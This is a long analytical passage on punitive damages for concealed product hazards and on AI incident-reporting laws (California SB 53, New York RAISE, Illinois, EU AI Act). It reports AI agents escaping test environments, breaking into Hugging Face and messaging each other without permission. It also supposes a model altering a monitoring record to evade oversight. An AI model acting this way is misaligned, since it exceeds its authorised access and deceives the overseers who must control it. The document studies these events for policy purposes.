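Punitive damages require more than carelessness. In California the plaintiff must show, by clear and convincing evidence, that the firm acted with oppression, fraud or malice. The statute defines fraud to include deliberate concealment of a material fact, and malice to include wilful and conscious disregard of other people's safety. Other states use words such as "reckless" or "wanton" for much the same conduct.

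A firm can't consciously disregard a danger it hasn't noticed, so these trials depend on what the firm knew and who within it knew. A California corporation owes punitive damages only if an officer, director or managing agent took part in the conduct or approved it. If only the engineer saw Halden's report, the family would probably recover only compensation. If the report reached the chief executive, who told the sales team to carry on, the family could also seek punitive damages.

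In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981), the Pinto case, the California Court of Appeal held that conscious disregard of the danger to others was enough to show malice, rejecting Ford's argument that malice required an intention to hurt someone. A former Ford engineer had testified that senior managers knew, when they approved production, that the fuel tank was weak and that fixes were cheap.

The jury awarded Richard Grimshaw, the passenger who survived, $2,516,000 in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages against Ford. The trial judge then made him choose between a new trial and giving up all but $3.5 million of the punitive damages, according to the opinion in Open Casebook's *Punitive Damages*. He took the $3.5 million, and the appeal court upheld it. The heirs of Lilly Gray, the driver who died, received $559,680 and no punitive damages, because California did not allow punitive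 damages in wrongful death suits.

### The case for a multiplier

Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, gave a reason for making a firm pay more than the victim lost that has little to do with malice. Suppose an injury causes a loss L, and the firm has to pay for it with probability p. If the court sets total damages at D, the firm expects to pay p × D for each injury. That equals the harm when

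D = L / p

Subtracting the compensation leaves the punitive part:

L / p − L = L × (1 − p) / p

If a quarter of victims recover damages, total damages should be four times the loss, including a punitive part of three times the loss. If 5 percent recover, the total should be twenty times the loss, including a punitive part of nineteen times. Suppose a hidden fault injures four people, each losing $500,000, and only one sues. The court should award her $2 million, the total loss from all four injuries.

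If courts multiply damages to offset a firm's chance of escaping liability, a firm that warns its customers and invites claims owes little or nothing extra, because it is almost certain to be held liable. The multiplier therefore favours disclosure without requiring courts to examine motives. Polinsky and Shavell argued that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages only where the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability, and that the law's emphasis on bad conduct and the defendant's wealth conflicts with good deterrence. By their test, a huge oil spill that nobody could miss would not call for punitive damages. They made an exception for malicious acts, where punitive damages may be needed to take away a gain that society does not value.

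Their test would also cover firms that current law misses. The solvent maker expected to pay $2 million if it didn't test and $17 million if it did. Multiplying the damages by twenty would raise the expected cost of not testing to $40 million, so the firm would test. But a jury could hardly find conscious disregard, because the firm had no study and thought the chance of harm was one in five. *Penalizing Punitive Damages* (Calandrillo, 2010) would drop the conscious disregard requirement and award punitive damages wherever a firm might escape liability, even if it did nothing egregious.

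Multiplying damages to make up for victims who don't sue can make the firm pay too much, because a larger award also leads more victims to sue. Hylton and Miceli pointed out in *Should Tort Damages Be Multiplied?* (2005) that some victims stay out of court only because suing costs too much. If one victim in ten sues and the court multiplies damages by ten, all ten may sue, and the firm pays ten times the harm. If the share who sue rises in proportion to the award, the right multiplier is about 3.2, because 32 percent of victims then sue and the firm's total payment equals the harm.

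Hylton and Miceli used two RAND Corporation studies of American litigation to estimate how much courts should multiply damages. Their preliminary estimates were about two for torts in general and 1.5 for car accidents, and they found no reason to multiply malpractice awards. They assumed that victims know who injured them and don't sue only because of the cost, so two is probably too low when a firm has hidden the hazard.

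Under negligence, a smaller damages multiplier may be enough to deter a firm, since a firm that takes reasonable care isn't liable. Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, concluded that the effects of uncertain liability are too varied to support a general rule of multiplying damages. Hylton and Miceli likewise found that a multiplier of about one was enough to make firms take reasonable care across the tort system. The pressure cooker example partly supports this. If only a quarter of victims recover and the court treats a recall as reasonable care, multiplying the firm's damages by just over 1.2 makes a recall cheaper than silence.

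### The Supreme Court's ratios

The U.S. Supreme Court has limited punitive damages, including in *BMW v. Gore* (1996), a concealment case about paint rather than safety. BMW had repainted some new cars damaged before sale without telling the buyers. Ira Gore, an Alabama doctor, discovered he had bought one. The jury put his loss at $4,000 and awarded $4 million in punitive damages, which the Alabama Supreme Court halved.

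Gore's lawyers showed that BMW had sold 983 such cars nationwide. At $4,000 each, the total loss was about $3.9 million, so the jury's award was close to what the multiplier gives if almost no other buyers recovered damages. The Supreme Court held that the reduced award, which was 500 times the compensation, violated due process. It told courts to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, the ratio of punitive damages to the harm, and the civil penalties for similar conduct. It also objected to Alabama punishing BMW for sales in states where they were lawful. Only 14 of the cars had been sold in Alabama, for a total loss of $56,000. When the case returned, the Alabama court allowed $50,000 in punitive damages, bringing Gore's total to $54,000.

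*State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) concerned an insurer that refused to settle claims against one of its customers. The Utah Supreme Court had upheld $145 million in punitive damages on $1 million of compensation, partly because the insurer's secretive conduct would be punished in at most one case in 50,000. The U.S. Supreme Court said that those odds had little to do with the harm to the Campbells. It held that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of compensation would satisfy due process. It suggested that four times compensation might be close to the limit, and that an equal amount might be the most allowed when compensation is already substantial.

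In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), a smoker's widow in Oregon had won $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages for deceit. The California Court of Appeal summarised the decision in *Buell-Wilson v. Ford Motor Company*, saying that courts must, on request, take steps to ensure that jurors do not punish a firm for harming people outside the lawsuit. Jurors may still consider that harm when they judge how reprehensible the conduct was.

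The decision is hard to reconcile with the multiplier, which is meant to make one plaintiff's award cover the victims who never sued. *Economic Analysis of Punitive Damages* (Sharkey 2013) argues that the Court has preferred retribution to economic deterrence, but that states may still adopt deterrence as their aim.

The table shows how these ratios affect a firm that stays silent. Each of the last four columns gives the share of the total harm the firm expects to pay if courts use the multiplier but cannot exceed the limit.

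| Share of victims who recover | Punitive multiple needed | No punitive damages | Limit of 1 | Limit of 4 | Limit of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 25% | 3 | 25% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 9 | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| 5% | 19 | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| 1% | 99 | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |

Limiting punitive damages to nine times compensatory damages therefore weakens deterrence only when fewer than one victim in ten recovers damages. Below that rate, the worst gaps are in common diseases that develop slowly, because their victims seldom learn what made them ill. The table also understates how much the limits weaken deterrence, because it assumes that every victim who recovers damages wins the largest punitive award allowed.

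Punishment is also weak when small losses are spread over many buyers, because few of them will sue. In *Johnson v. Ford Motor Co.* (2005), buyers of a used car accused Ford of hiding its transmission repairs when reselling it. According to the California Supreme Court, they presented evidence that the practice earned Ford millions of dollars a year in California. The jury awarded $17,811.60 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages. Two rounds of appeals reduced the punitive damages to $175,000, nearly ten times the compensation. At that ratio, Ford would pay for all the losses the practice caused only if about one in eleven affected buyers sued and won similar awards.

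The Supreme Court said in *Gore* that a higher ratio might be justified if the injury was hard to detect, or if especially bad conduct caused only a small economic loss. Both conditions are common in concealment cases, and some large ratios have survived. After the Supreme Court sent the Williams case back, Oregon's courts again upheld the award, which was about 97 times the compensation, and the Supreme Court let it stand in 2009.

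Other courts have read the decisions more strictly. The California Court of Appeal had upheld $290 million in punitive damages against Ford, on about $5 million of compensation, for deaths and injuries in a Bronco that rolled over. In *Romo v. Ford Motor*, decided after *State Farm*, it re-examined the purpose of punitive damages, including how *Grimshaw* had treated that purpose, and cut the award to about $23.7 million. FindLaw's *A Recent California Appellate Decision* interpreted the Supreme Court as having ruled out awards based on the total harm a firm had caused. By April 2009 the largest punitive award to survive appeal in California appeared to be the $55 million in *Buell-Wilson*, another rollover suit against Ford, according to *The Largest Punitive Damages Award to Survive Appeal in California?* (2009), a list by the defence law firm Horvitz & Levy.

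### State limits

Many states limit punitive damages, some much more tightly than the Constitution does. Virginia caps them at $350,000 whatever the loss. If an injury costs $1 million, a firm that hid the hazard pays for the whole harm under that cap only if at least 74 percent of victims recover damages. Nebraska doesn't allow punitive damages.

Florida usually limits punitive damages to three times the compensation or $500,000, whichever is greater. The limit rises to four times the compensation or $2 million, whichever is greater, if the firm acted solely for unreasonable financial gain and its policymakers actually knew of the danger. A firm whose top managers hid a hazard to keep selling would usually meet both conditions. But even if courts awarded the full four times, 20 percent of victims would have to recover for the firm to pay as much as the total harm it caused, compared with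 25 percent at three times.

Georgia does not cap punitive damages in product cases, but it allows only one punitive award against a maker for the same act, however many people the product hurt, and the state takes three-quarters of it. The one-award rule protects firms from paying repeatedly for one decision, but it also defeats the multiplier, which works only if every successful plaintiff receives the larger sum.

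Most countries in continental Europe do not award punitive damages, and in 1992 Germany's highest civil court refused to enforce the punitive part of a California judgment. English courts can award them against a defendant who calculated that the profit from a wrong would exceed the compensation. This covers a firm that hides a hazard to protect its sales, but such awards are rare.

### Jurors and cost-benefit analysis

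In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered GM to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages after a fire severely burned people in a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu. The jury had learned that GM had compared the cost of burn injuries with the cost of changing the design. The trial judge later cut the award to about $1.1 billion.

Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, tested whether a company is more likely to be punished if it has weighed a risk against the cost of a safer design. Almost 500 jury-eligible people each considered a car accident. Some read that the company had done this analysis, and others read that it had done none. The analysis made punitive awards more frequent, even when the company had done it soundly. Companies that used a higher value of life, as government agencies do, also faced larger penalties, even though a company that puts a higher value on life will fit more safety devices.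 The jurors apparently took the figure as a starting point for the award.

If real jurors behave this way, a firm has a reason not to write down its analysis of a hazard, or not to make one. MacCoun replied in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* that the result was unsurprising after the Pinto controversy. The participants also judged a short written case on their own, without lawyers or witnesses to explain why a company might compare costs with lives. But deliberation may not help much, because mock juries in other experiments gave larger and more erratic awards after discussing a case.

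Viscusi (2002), in *Punitive Damages*, found that award levels depended on how the company presented its analysis at trial, so good lawyers may be able to reduce the penalty. A second experiment in the same article suggested that jurors could not or would not follow instructions designed to produce efficient awards, so juries may not apply the multiplier.

Neither study fully settles how jurors would treat a firm that analysed a hazard and then told its customers about it. The 2000 study mainly compared companies that had made an analysis with companies that had not. A firm that can show jurors both its figures and its warning is in a much better position than one whose figures come out in litigation discovery.

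Viscusi and the psychologist Reid Hastie also argued that jurors who know an accident happened overestimate how likely it seemed beforehand. Lempert, in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, disputed that their evidence justified changing the jury's role. Hindsight should distort jurors' judgment least in a case like Halden's, where a dated report records what the firm thought at the time.

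### Unpredictable awards and firms that cannot pay

The unpredictability of punitive damages seems to have concerned the Supreme Court most in *Exxon Shipping v. Baker* (2008), according to *The Exxon Valdez Case and Regularizing Punishment* (Fisher, 2009). A jury had originally awarded $5 billion in punitive damages for the 1989 oil spill. The Court reduced the award to about $507.5 million, equal to the compensatory damages, and limited punitive damages in maritime cases to the amount of compensatory damages.

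The Court based its limit partly on the median ratio of punitive to compensatory damages in past verdicts. Hersch and Viscusi (2010), in *Punitive Damages by Numbers*, objected that this had no sound scientific basis. Half of all awards are above the median by definition, so being above it does not in itself make an award excessive. A fixed ratio does make awards easier to predict than leaving the amount to an angry jury. But Calandrillo, who had contributed to a brief against Exxon, thought a ratio limit made no economic sense because it ignores the chance that the firm will escape liability.

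Nobody can calculate the multiplier without knowing p, the chance that the firm has to pay, and concealment hides victims who would need to be counted to estimate it. For accounting fraud, the estimate that about a third of cases come to light would imply punitive damages of twice the loss. There is no such estimate for product hazards. Working backwards from actual awards to p gives odd results. The original punitive award in Grimshaw would have been right if Ford had a 2 percent chance of having to pay, and the reduced award if the chance was 42 percent. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury made Meta and Google pay equal sums in compensation and punitive damages, which would have been right if the chance was 50 percent.

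Punitive damages are also rare. According to Sharkey, 3 to 5 percent of civil cases filed in state courts go to trial, and juries award punitive damages in less than 5 percent of those, or fewer than one in 400 filed cases. The threat of punitive damages still raises what firms pay to settle, so they affect more cases than the ones in which juries award them. But a manager deciding whether to send a warning letter would struggle to estimate the risk.

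California and some other states forbid insurers to pay punitive damages on a firm's behalf. Once an award exceeds the firm's assets, increasing it adds no deterrence, and the first plaintiffs to win judgments may leave nothing for the rest. Allowing insurance would get more victims paid, and insurers might insist on safety audits. Opponents usually reply that a firm should not be able to insure itself against punishment for deliberate deceit. That argument is persuasive when applied to a director who knowingly hides a test report, but less so when applied to the shareholders and customers of a large company.

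Polinsky and Shavell shared that doubt about punishing corporations. They observed that a punitive award often does little to the employees who made the decision, while shareholders and customers pay for it. The prison terms for the Gree executives punished the people responsible, which damages against a company may not do.

### Do punitive damages make products safer?

The evidence that punitive damages deter is weak. Viscusi's *The Social Costs of Punitive Damages Against Corporations* (1998) compared states that allow punitive damages with the few that do not, using accident rates, chemical spills, malpractice injuries and insurance data, and found no significant deterrent effect.

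Comparing states can't isolate the effect of punitive damages on national firms. A carmaker that fears a California jury sells the same car in Nebraska, so drivers in both states get any extra safety that results. This objection is weaker for medical malpractice, because doctors mostly work in one state, and Viscusi found no effect there either. He also measured injuries and spills, not warnings or recalls, so his results provide little evidence on whether the threat of punitive damages makes a firm more willing to disclose a hazard it has already found.

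## What must AI developers report about dangerous capabilities and incidents?

Punitive damages can punish a firm for hiding a hazard only after someone has been hurt and has sued. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, tries to get information from the makers of the most powerful AI models sooner. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), in AGORA's online archive of AI legislation, reproduces the text.

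### What California requires

The Act defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained or started to train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Most of the duties apply to large frontier developers.

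Those duties concern catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human supervision, or escaping human control. The single-incident requirement excludes a chatbot that harms thousands of users one at a time, even if the developer's own research clearly shows the harm.

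A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it decides that a model is dangerous, what it then does about it, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it manages the risks of using its models in-house. It must follow the framework, review it every year, and publish any material change within 30 days, with reasons. But the developer chooses the thresholds, so it can make violations less likely by committing to less. A California State Assembly committee analysis noted that the bill prescribed no particular standards for these disclosures.

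A developer must also publish a transparency report whenever it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Large developers must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outsiders took part. A system card, which many developers already publish to describe a model's tests, can serve as the report. Developers may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must explain the removals and keep the full version for five years.

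A company does not need to publish a transparency report for a model it uses only internally, because it has not released the model. But a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are confidential, though an earlier version of the bill might have made the assessments public. A later committee analysis by the California State Assembly (2025) lists the removal of such assessments from the public disclosure requirements among the bill's amendments.

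Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Silence alone probably doesn't break this rule, but a transparency report that describes reassuring test results and omits an alarming one might.

### Why a dangerous finding is not an incident

A frontier developer of any size must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The Act counts these events as critical safety incidents:

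- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

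Deception is the only incident category that can apply before anyone is harmed. A dangerous-capability finding, meaning evidence that a model could help cause serious harm, is therefore not an incident. A misalignment finding, meaning evidence that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend, deceives, or exceeds its authorised scope, is an incident only if it fits the deception category. The committee analysis shows that this is partly the result of late amendments, which narrowed some categories to events that cause actual harm.

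Marlow, a hypothetical developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, discovers in June that its unreleased model can break into hospital networks without human help. If Marlow uses the model in-house and assesses the risk of doing so, it must send the state a summary of that assessment within about three months. If it releases the model in September, its transparency report must summarise the assessment. But if Marlow neither uses nor releases the model, it doesn't have to tell anyone about the discovery.

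If Marlow instead makes the same discovery in November, two months after the release, the Act doesn't require it to update the transparency report until it releases a new or substantially modified model. Marlow's framework might commit it to reassessing the model and adding safeguards, but not necessarily to warning the hospitals. SB 53 therefore has no real equivalent of the post-sale duty to warn, although a court might still apply that duty under ordinary tort law.

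Many actual incidents may also fall outside the definition. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), which carries an announcement from Governor Gavin Newsom, refers to dozens of recent cases in which AI models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. If nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion, a developer could argue that no catastrophic risk had materialised. It would then have to report the escape only if the model had also deceived the developer. The exception for tests covers those designed to provoke deception, so a model that deceives its developer during a hacking test may still trigger a report.

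### When the clock starts

The Act does not define "discovering". Suppose that on 1 March a Marlow engineer sees in the logs that a model altered a monitoring record to hide what it did during ordinary coding work. On 4 March the safety team concludes that the model was probably evading oversight and that this makes a catastrophe materially more likely. On 20 March a committee classifies the event as a critical safety incident. Marlow's report is due in California on 16 March if the engineer discovered the incident, on 19 March if the safety team did, and on 4 April if discovery requires the committee's classification.

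The Office of Emergency Services could start the reporting period when a developer should have recognised the incident, as NHTSA does with car defects, but the Act does not require it to.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is stricter. New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), the codified section on incidents, gives a developer 72 hours to report after determining that an incident has occurred, or after learning facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one has. Marlow's deadline would probably be 7 March. But because the two triggers are joined by "or", Marlow's lawyers might argue that it could wait for the committee and report by 23 March. Illinois's law uses only the reasonable-belief trigger, which removes that argument.

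The rules for household products treat a company as knowing what a careful company would have found, but none of the three states does this for AI developers. A developer can therefore avoid learning facts it would have to report by never reading its logs. The published framework limits this a little, because it must explain how the developer identifies incidents, and a large developer breaks the law if it abandons the monitoring described there.

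### New York, Illinois and the European Union

The state laws resemble each other because New York and Illinois borrowed heavily from California. Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments brought New York's bill closer to California's when she signed it in December 2025 (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). The table sets out the duty to report incidents. All three states also require developers to report threats to life within 24 hours.

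| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Publicity | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services | Exempt from public-records law; anonymised annual summary from 2027 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same definition | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Exempt; annual summary from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
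| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Same definition | 72 hours from reasonable belief | State emergency agency and attorney general | Exempt; annual summary by 2029 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Death, or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Generally confidential | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

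Under New York's law, the new office must agree to any departure from the three-month schedule for summaries of internal risk, whereas in California the developer picks the schedule. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) also lets the office consider adding reporting requirements by regulation, so it could ask for dangerous findings without new legislation.

Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor, but California and New York do not, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an audit every year from 2028. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer or charge a fee that depends on the result. It can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted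 copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

The audit covers the section of the Illinois law on frameworks and transparency. Incident reporting is in a different section, so an auditor would examine how a developer says it identifies incidents but would not necessarily search for ones it failed to report. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that California has no systematic way to verify compliance with SB 53. The advocacy group expected enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. This worry seems fair, since neither GM's nor DuPont's regulator found the key evidence by itself.

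The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. A single death can count as a serious incident, however the model contributed to it.

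The Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 that developers can sign to show that they comply. Signatories agree to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten and other serious harm within 15. Before releasing a model, they send the AI Office a safety report that includes the results of their evaluations. They must update it if they have reason to think their case for the model's safety no longer holds.

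Marlow would therefore probably have to report its November discovery to the AI Office in Europe even if nobody had attacked a hospital, but the hospitals might not hear of it. The EU duties mainly concern models on the European market, however, so the state laws may lead to more disclosure about a model that Marlow keeps for its own use. The code is also voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it, although the AI Act still binds the company.

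### Reports in court, and safe harbours

A victim cannot sue a developer just for failing to report. New York and Illinois expressly create no private right to sue, and in California only the attorney general can seek the penalty. All three states exempt incident reports from public-records requests.

A plaintiff in an ordinary negligence suit can still demand the developer's own copy in discovery. Congress protected one kind of consumer-product report from discovery, but the three state laws include no similar protection. They preserve existing rights and remedies, and New York's allows a developer to argue that someone else caused the harm. In the EU, a court can similarly order a maker to disclose evidence under the new Product Liability Directive.

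An incident report would show what Marlow knew and when, as the engineer's test does for Halden. The unredacted transparency report, which Marlow must keep for five years, could do the same. Marlow may amend an incident report as it learns more, so an early report doesn't commit it to its first theory of what happened. But unlike the rules for medical devices, the laws do not expressly provide that a report is not an admission of fault.

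Developers could also be less candid because of who receives their reports. In Illinois, reports go directly to the attorney general, the only official who can seek a penalty. The office that receives reports in New York must consider passing them to the attorney general, and the office in California can choose to do so.

A safe harbour, a rule that shields a firm from some liability if it meets stated conditions, could offset these risks. The EPA's audit policy is something like one, but SB 53 has no comparable protection for developers that report early. Its closest provision avoids duplicate reporting by letting a developer comply with a federal incident-reporting rule instead of California's, if California designates the federal rule as at least equivalent.

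A later California law, SB 813, comes closer to a safe harbour, but only for audits. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that the state will recognise independent organisations that can assess AI systems. Developers don't have to hire them, but an audit can help reduce liability for harm. This gives developers a reason to let outsiders examine their systems, though it does not specifically reward them for telling the state or the public what the outsiders find. In Europe, the Commission must consider commitments under the code of practice when it sets a fine, which is a modest reward for signing.

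### What silence costs

The American penalties are small. For Marlow, $1 million is about 26 minutes of revenue. If it thinks the state has a one in four chance of discovering an unreported incident, its expected penalty for staying silent is at most $250,000. If reporting would cost $5 million in legal work and delayed sales, the penalty would have to exceed $20 million to make reporting cheaper, according to the formula Polinsky and Shavell proposed for punitive damages.

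SB 53's maximum penalty was $10 million before late amendments lowered it, and even that would have fallen short. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York's 2026 amendment also cut the state's maximum penalties by 90 percent, from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. In the EU, the maximum fine of 3 percent of turnover would be $600 million for Marlow, so the same one in four chance puts the expected cost at up to $150 million.

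These are maximums, and real penalties may be much lower. But one cover-up can break several rules. If Marlow failed to report, published a misleading statement and ignored its own framework, California could seek $3 million. A company that stays silent also risks lawsuits and the loss of government and business customers, which probably matter more to a company like Marlow than the statutory penalty.

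A smaller frontier developer faces even less legal risk under the statutes. It must report incidents and may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, but the penalty provisions in all three states name only large developers.

### The federal position

As of the end of November 2026, no federal statute appears to impose a general duty on AI developers to report dangerous findings or incidents. On 29 September, President Trump and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with no legal force at the White House. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to police themselves through internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* contrasted the companies' executives' support for self-regulation with the bills that Governor Newsom was considering that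 week.

The accord might catch hazards that a company would otherwise miss, but the company's board would still decide whether to disclose a hazard, because the external auditor reports only to the board. California would also find it hard to accept the accord in place of SB 53, because a federal substitute has to set standards for incident reporting.

Federal politicians have tried several times to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though the order cannot repeal state statutes. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and international rules up to June 2026, reports that the government's stated goal is a national framework that would displace the state laws.

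California's SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. Developers would still have a duty to report if Congress replaced it with a national version of the same rules, but if Congress only banned state rules, they would again decide for themselves what to disclose, subject to whatever ordinary liability survived.

### The first year of SB 53

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study published in November 2026 with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy. The state trusts developers to design their own safeguards and disclose the reasons for them, and officials then check the claims. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) set out this approach before the law passed.

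According to the Carnegie account, some risks that were hypothetical when SB 53 passed are now documented. Models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and entered outside databases without permission. Yet basic questions about applying the law remained open after its first year, including which companies it should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. Ziosi and her co-authors also wrote that California still had to ensure that the government received enough information about serious incidents. Their concern is consistent with the gaps in the definition of an incident, which could keep the events they describe out of official reports.

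The study benefits from inside knowledge of the system, but that is also a reason for some caution. One author has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, and another has joined Anthropic. A member of the advisory group now works at OpenAI.

The public cannot yet judge how well developers comply, because California's first anonymised summary of incidents is not due until January 2027. A low count could mean that few incidents occurred, that few met the definition, or that developers did not report them, and readers may not be able to tell which from an aggregated summary. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026) compares the three state laws and groups their requirements under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

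California may move first. On 18 November Newsom published recommendations from a group of experts he had convened in September. They would have the state set baseline safety standards, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, widen incident reporting and allow officials to order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model. They would also let the state limit the use of AI to design its own successors without human input. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) described the recommendations as proposals for legislation to close a federal "gap" in oversight. Of these measures, compulsory testing would most reduce developers' incentive not to look for dangerous capabilities, because they could no longer keep a capability out of their files by leaving it untested.

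## What have AI developers disclosed, and what came out another way?

Until California publishes its first summary of incident reports, outsiders learn about AI hazards from what developers publish and what victims, researchers and journalists find out for themselves.

### What developers publish routinely

The risk assessments that developers summarise in their system cards can draw on several kinds of evidence. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists as sources the company's own evaluations, outside research, expert advice, monitoring after release and, where relevant, investigations of serious incidents.

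*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about how they build, test and distribute their main models. The researchers asked companies to report on their own practices. For six companies, including Anthropic and xAI, they gathered the information themselves, using AI agents to search for it and checking each item by hand.

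The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the average of 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in a middle group that averaged 36.

The fall in scores since 2024 probably overstates how much less companies disclose. The researchers rewrote many questions for 2025, and companies had gained points in 2024 by sharing information that had not been public. But some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

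Companies generally published evaluations of their models' risks as well as their capabilities, but they often said little about their methods, and outsiders could seldom reproduce the results. Only some companies let outsiders test a model before release, and none adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. Readers therefore can't easily tell whether a reassuring safety result means that the model is safe or that the test was weak. Halden would create the same problem by announcing that its heater had passed a fire test without describing the test.

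The scores also don't seem to fit the unravelling that Grossman and Milgrom described, in which each firm's disclosure forces the next one to follow. IBM's openness has not pushed xAI to disclose as much. Wan and colleagues concluded that the scores mostly reflect how much each company cares about transparency, and they did not expect market forces to improve many of the weakest areas. They suggested that the biggest developers want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one.

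The public would also have learned little from a high score about the most serious known incident of 2026, because the index covers flagship products and the model mainly responsible was one OpenAI used only for research.

### Flaws that outsiders report

Many software companies invite outsiders to report security flaws, and some pay for the reports through bug bounties. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for these reporting channels at 264 companies that build AI products. They found that 96 (36 percent) had no channel for reports, and only 48 (18 percent) mentioned flaws specific to AI.

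Companies were most willing to accept reports that resembled ordinary security problems. Methods of copying a model were in scope 90 percent of the time, and prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a model reads) 71 percent. Harmful output was in scope 45 percent of the time, jailbreaks (ways of talking a model out of its safety rules) 27 percent, and false statements by the model 17 percent.

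Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 recorded AI incidents. Most of those incidents concerned harmful content, which the policies were least likely to cover. Companies may have sound reasons for excluding it, since a jailbreak is harder to fix than a leaking database and paying for every false answer would be very expensive. But excluding it also means companies receive fewer reports of the problems that most often reach the public.

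The sample includes many small companies that build products on other firms' models. The 17 percent that specified which AI reports they wanted were typically model providers, so the largest developers probably do better than the sample's averages.

### How the 2026 incidents came to light

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. Hundreds of agents, programs in which a model carries out tasks by itself, left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers.

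OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's own chronology. The intrusion took place from about 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert about the company's systems on 19 July, and staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI notified Hugging Face and publicly disclosed its role on 21 July.

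In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages without permission and reaching the internet when they should not have. OpenAI says the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know about the agents' message board or grasp its significance. This resembles GM's ignition switch case, in which some employees knew the airbags could lose power and others knew the switch was weak.

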